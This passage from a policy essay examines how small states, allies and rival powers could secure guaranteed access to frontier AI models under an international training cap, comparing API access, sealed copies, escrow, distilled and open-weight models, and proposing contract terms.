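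| Sealed copy | Little: current offers cover inference, not tuning | For a while: until the key expires | Possibly everything: a broken seal exposes the weights | Yes, but without a connection only when the key expires | Rarely: it can't see the questions |
| Escrow with a standby service | Little: the custodian runs the model | Yes, if the custodian agrees | Some risk: thieves have a second target | No: the custodian decides | Only if the custodian shares its logs |
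| Distilled model | Nearly everything: it can read the weights | Yes, indefinitely | The student's abilities: anyone can copy it | No: nobody can recall readable weights | No: the recipient runs it alone |
| Raw compute (owned chips) | Everything it has the skill to build | Yes, until the chips wear out | Whatever the recipient trains or downloads | Slowly: by refusing replacements | Hardly, without inspectors |

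If a recipient can ignore the provider's objections, the provider can't stop it, so no arrangement in the table satisfies both sides. The standby service comes closest because it leaves the decision to a third party.

An open-weight model would get the same ratings as the distilled model, and a recipient can obtain one without anyone's agreement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case a supplier restricts its own models. They cost little to keep, so all three mixtures below can include one.

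In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht identifies three dangers for a state that imports AI: the supplier may overcharge it, ration its access or cut it off. Competition between suppliers deals with overcharging. Rationing is harder to avoid because a state can't stockpile a model's future answers as it would oil, so it needs several sources of computing power. Leicht thinks no state can fully eliminate the risk of a cutoff at a bearable cost, and recommends secure local systems for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

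### A small state with no large data centre

Suppose the health ministry belongs to a poor country with unreliable electricity and a few dozen AI engineers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls such places "compute deserts", as opposed to countries that have the chips to train models or at least run them.

Raw compute wouldn't work for this country, because a gift of 1,000 chips would need a building, a power supply and staff that it doesn't have. A training cap would also forbid the most ambitious use of the chips. A sealed copy of a frontier model has the same practical problems. API access needs only a connection, but on its own it leaves the clinics exposed to an order like the one in June.

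The best combination is API access from two providers under different governments, a place in a standby service shared with other small states, and one server running an open-weight model. An American and a Chinese provider are unlikely to stop service on the same day, so the ministry can switch from one to the other if it has tested its prompts on both.

The server can be small. If the ministry processes 100,000 clinic reports a day, and the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 for each, it handles 130 million tokens a day. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token needs about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or about 10¹⁹ a day. A server with eight H200 chips can perform almost 7 × 10²⁰ a day at its rated speed, nearly 70 times as many. Real systems run well below that speed, but one server should still be enough. It would also be below the size at which MIRI's draft treaty requires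 a declaration.

At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $256,000. Dennis and colleagues put the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices the ministry's API bill would be $750 a day, or $274,000 a year. Answers of the same quality cost far less now, so the server won't save the ministry money, but it would serve as insurance.

The ministry may have bigger problems than access to AI. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 countries, adds that foreign providers largely fail to meet the development needs of poorer countries. A sensible government might therefore accept a smaller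 token allowance in exchange for rural internet connections and training for its engineers.

### An ally with its own data centre and security service

Britain is a good model for the second case. It has data centres, an intelligence service that already uses American cloud technology, and a respected AI Security Institute (AISI), but it has still found access unreliable. In September, after the June suspension, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that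 the White House had changed its mind by 11 October.

Other allies have had less. On 2 June, Anthropic opened its defensive cybersecurity programme to European bodies including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the American order came ten days later (Andersson Lipcsey, 2026).

API access alone is not enough for an ally defending its networks against attackers with near-frontier models. Its security service needs a model most urgently during a crisis, when the supplier's government is also most likely to ration or restrict access. It would also have to send secret questions abroad. The ally can't rely on a distilled model either, because the model's hacking skills would have been removed.

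The best mixture for an ally is a sealed frontier model in its own data centre, with the key service on site, an open-weight model in reserve, and ordinary API access for everyone outside the security service. The ally could probably break the seal if it tried hard enough, but it would be risking its intelligence-sharing and military ties with the provider's government for a model it could already use. This makes the risk of a broken seal tolerable with an ally, though it wouldn't be with a rival.

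The provider still couldn't see what the security service asked. It would have to accept this, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, or withhold the most dangerous version. In practice the two governments would need an agreement of their own. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, in The Jerusalem Post). An ally's government should insist on being the partner itself, because if only its banks and power companies have access, it has no right to object when they lose it.

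### A rival that joins the cap in return for access

The recipient may also be a rival power that could train a frontier model but agrees to stop if it can use the provider's. If the provider is American, this rival would most likely be China.

A sealed copy is the worst choice for a rival state. The rival has national laboratories, a strong motive and no alliance to lose, and a successful attack would give it the weights permanently. Escrow that ends in a release of weights would be almost as tempting. API access would be unacceptable to the rival, because the provider could read its questions and stop answering them. Extra chips would give the rival the means to break the cap.

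The remaining option is a model that runs on neutral ground from the first day, with several states each holding part of the key and inspectors from both sides at the site. The rival would use this model for medicine, science and industry. It would keep its own older models for secret work, and MIRI's draft treaty would let it keep running them. The neutral site would need people to guard it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many treaty proposals depend on technical tools that don't yet exist in a usable form, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

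The rival's best protection would be its ability to restart training, so it should keep its training clusters idle under inspection instead of dismantling them. If a replacement model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, would train it in about 88 days. Allowing the same time again for preparation and testing, the rival would want about 180 days' notice before losing access.

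The provider would dislike this, because the rival would only have paused and could restart in six months. But if the rival dismantled everything, it would have only the provider's promise to rely on, and the provider would have less to lose by breaking that promise as its lead grew. The two sides could move in stages, with the rival idling some of its clusters each time the neutral site had run for an agreed period without interruption.

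This is the weakest of the three recommendations. It needs a host that both powers trust and more cooperation than they have ever shown over AI. If they couldn't agree on a site, a cap without guaranteed access would be safer than a sealed copy in the rival's capital, though the rival might then refuse to join.

### What a guarantee has to specify

Draft treaties contain few details about access. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article on sharing benefits, in which each state "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" to establish measures for distributing them. That commitment is too vague for a hospital to plan around. A useful guarantee would specify at least the following terms.

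**Model version and updates.** In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests asking for access to frontier models that at least matches the American commercial market's. Compliance is easy to check, but a provider could comply while keeping its best model off the market, as Anthropic has with Mythos 5. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) also foresees a problem of different countries getting different versions of the same American system. The guarantee should therefore include a minimum test score, as an escrow agreement would. The recipient also needs the right to keep an old version while it tests the new one. Under a strict training cap, new versions would be rare, and "updates" would mostly mean repairs to filters and software.

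The contract should guarantee a minimum capacity by specifying how many tokens the recipient can use each day and how quickly the provider must respond. It also needs a rule for dividing capacity during a shortage. Suppose foreign customers account for a fifth of a provider's work and the provider loses a tenth of its chips. Foreign customers would lose half their service if the provider protected domestic customers, but only a tenth if it cut everyone equally. Leicht warns that exporters can always claim a shortage, so an auditor should be able to check the provider's total capacity.

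**Permitted uses.** Listing prohibited uses is safer than listing permitted ones, because nobody can foresee every legitimate use. The terms should also state whether the provider will fine-tune the model on request. Dennis and colleagues doubt that a provider can easily remove the capabilities that matter for national security and still share something valuable. Their doubt applies more to sharing with an ally's security service than with a health ministry.

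The **grounds for suspension** should be a short, closed list. Four seem defensible: evidence of serious misuse, an inspector-confirmed breach of the cap, a dangerous flaw in the model itself, and prolonged non-payment. The list shouldn't include tariff disputes. RUSI objects that a narrow group now decides questions of access on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders can't see. The guarantee should also protect a recipient that joins other alliances. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter that would tell members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, that they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the letter would go out.

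Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* observes that states are adopting foreign AI without adequate legal recourse or protection against its withdrawal. A provider must be able to act immediately in an emergency, but it could start by suspending only the function at issue, such as computer-security work, for seven days. A standing panel would have to approve any extension.

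The provider's government also has to sign, and to grant any export licence at the start, for the whole term. The figures below are opening positions for a negotiation.

| Term | Small state | Ally | Rival under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Best one on the provider's home market | The same, sealed, plus the restricted security version | An agreed version at a neutral site |
| New versions | On the day home customers get them | Within 30 days | By agreement; repairs at once |
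| Capacity | 130 million tokens a day for the health ministry, and equal cuts in a shortage | As much as its own chips allow | A fixed share of the neutral site |
| Uses | All lawful civil work | Civil work and defensive security | Civil work, with logs held by the custodian |
| Notice | 180 days | 90 days, built into the key | 180 days |
| If the provider breaks its promise | The standby service starts | The reserve model takes over | The rival may resume training |

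The small state gets long notice because it has few engineers to move its systems. The ally's 90 days' notice would cover a month of arbitration and two months to switch models.

### Is a guarantee needless, dangerous or a trap?

Dennis and colleagues, at GovAI, suggest that sharing may be redundant. They note that people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded Llama 2, that prices were falling, and that most users will never need to train a model. They are right about much of the ministry's work, since a free model a few months behind the frontier can sort clinic reports. The best reply is that markets spread AI only while governments allow it, as the June order showed. Their argument also depends on free models continuing to improve, which a training cap would stop.

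Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can increase risk, by giving dangerous tools to more people and by adding competitors who may neglect safety in order to catch up. A cap largely removes the danger from new competitors, because the recipients have agreed not to compete at the frontier. To limit the spread of dangerous tools, Dennis and colleagues suggest structured access through an API. This works, but it does so by making the recipient more dependent.

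That leads to their most serious warning, which is about coercion. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share generously at first, then threaten to stop once the recipient's public services relied on the model. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but created a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons.

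The strongest argument for a guarantee is that refusing one doesn't make a state independent. The ministry will use foreign models anyway, and a supplier can exploit an informal dependence more easily than one governed by a treaty with a closed list of grounds for suspension. But a guarantee may also encourage the ministry to build much more on the foreign model, which would increase the damage if the guarantee failed. This is the main reason to pay for a reserve and to rehearse using it.

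Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that commercial "sovereign AI" usually changes the form of a country's dependence on American companies instead of ending it. By June, Nvidia had helped set up AI data centres in 25 countries, but moving to another chip maker can mean rewriting a lot of software. American export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all given HAI money, which makes a finding so unwelcome to them more credible. HAI recommends open models to reduce dependence on any one developer, but acknowledges that these still need chips and cloud services.

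Leicht replies that open models are usually a generation behind and that nobody has promised to keep publishing them. China could stop once other countries had come to rely on its models. Leicht isn't neutral, since he co-wrote a proposal for exporting American AI to allies, but China's draft export controls have since made his point more plausible. Together the two arguments favour keeping an open model as a backup and using a closed one for work that needs the best. Despite HAI's finding, rearranging dependence is worthwhile if it turns a sudden loss of service into a slow one.

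### Trading access for safety

A provider can also offer access in exchange for keeping safety rules. Belfield proposes a version for chips, in which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced ones. In the version most relevant to a training cap, a provider would offer monitored use of its best models, and recipients would agree not to train their own and to stop dangerous models from spreading. Monitoring would let the provider see whether recipients were keeping their word about misuse.

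It is doubtful that anyone would believe the provider. Rich countries have promised for decades to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. The advantage of an access promise over an aid promise is that the recipient notices within minutes when the provider breaks it. A custodian with a working copy can then act. Without such a custodian, the recipient would give up control by exchanging its own capability for the provider's service.

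*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford working paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), combines both sides of the bargain in a scheme with three pillars: redistributing the economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. This is broader than an offer of API accounts, and it accounts for what the small state in the first case lacks.

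The second pillar can undermine the third, because an engineer who learns to fine-tune a model for clinics also learns much of what it takes to remove its safeguards. This conflict is severe only when the technology being shared is frontier weights or large clusters. If a scheme with both pillars covers these, its rules must specify which pillar takes priority. Electricity, internet connections, medical data and narrow tools for farming or diagnosis spread few dangerous abilities, and Dennis and colleagues think governments could start funding such things immediately.

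Two of the Oxford authors, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had earlier made a harsher argument in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They contend that sharing under American or Chinese control will probably reinforce the present concentration of power, and that "sharing" may resemble dependency. They cite global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in return. On this view, a country with a monitored API account remains a customer, however reliable the account is.

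Open weights would avoid that, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts wider participation in AI development among their benefits, but it stresses that the benefits don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model. The best reply to Wiaterek and Snoeij is that if a freely available model helped someone to start an epidemic, countries with weak health systems would probably lose the most lives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* tries to escape the dilemma by distributing weights widely and building the checks into the chips that run them, but those checks aren't ready. For now, the risk to poorer countries justifies controls on a few dangerous abilities. But it doesn't justify letting the controlling states alone decide who has misbehaved, so poorer countries have a strong claim to seats on the appeals panel.

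### What a recipient can offer

A provider gives something up when it guarantees access, so the recipient has to offer something in return. Chatham House advises states to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Leicht suggests building data centres that relieve the developers' shortage of chips and asking for access in return. Europe, Japan and South Korea are in the strongest position because they make the lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American AI depends on. But Brookings advises them not to use these as leverage, because Washington could retaliate.

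Most states have less to offer. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* considers whether Australia could use its critical minerals in this way. It calls Australia's position precarious because the country's strengths don't oblige the states that control frontier models to give it anything. Wiaterek and Snoeij are more hopeful about large markets such as India, and about poorer countries negotiating together.

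A training cap changes who has bargaining power, partly for the worse. A rival that could train a frontier model gives up a great deal by signing, so it can demand neutral hosting and six months' notice. A small state that could never have built such a model has little to offer the provider in return for the same terms. The states that pose the greatest danger would therefore tend to get the best guarantees, and others might start a training programme just to have something to trade. One remedy is a clause that extends the notice period, the closed list of grounds and the right of appeal to every state that keeps to the cap. These terms would burden a provider far less when the recipient is a small health ministry than when it is a rival power.
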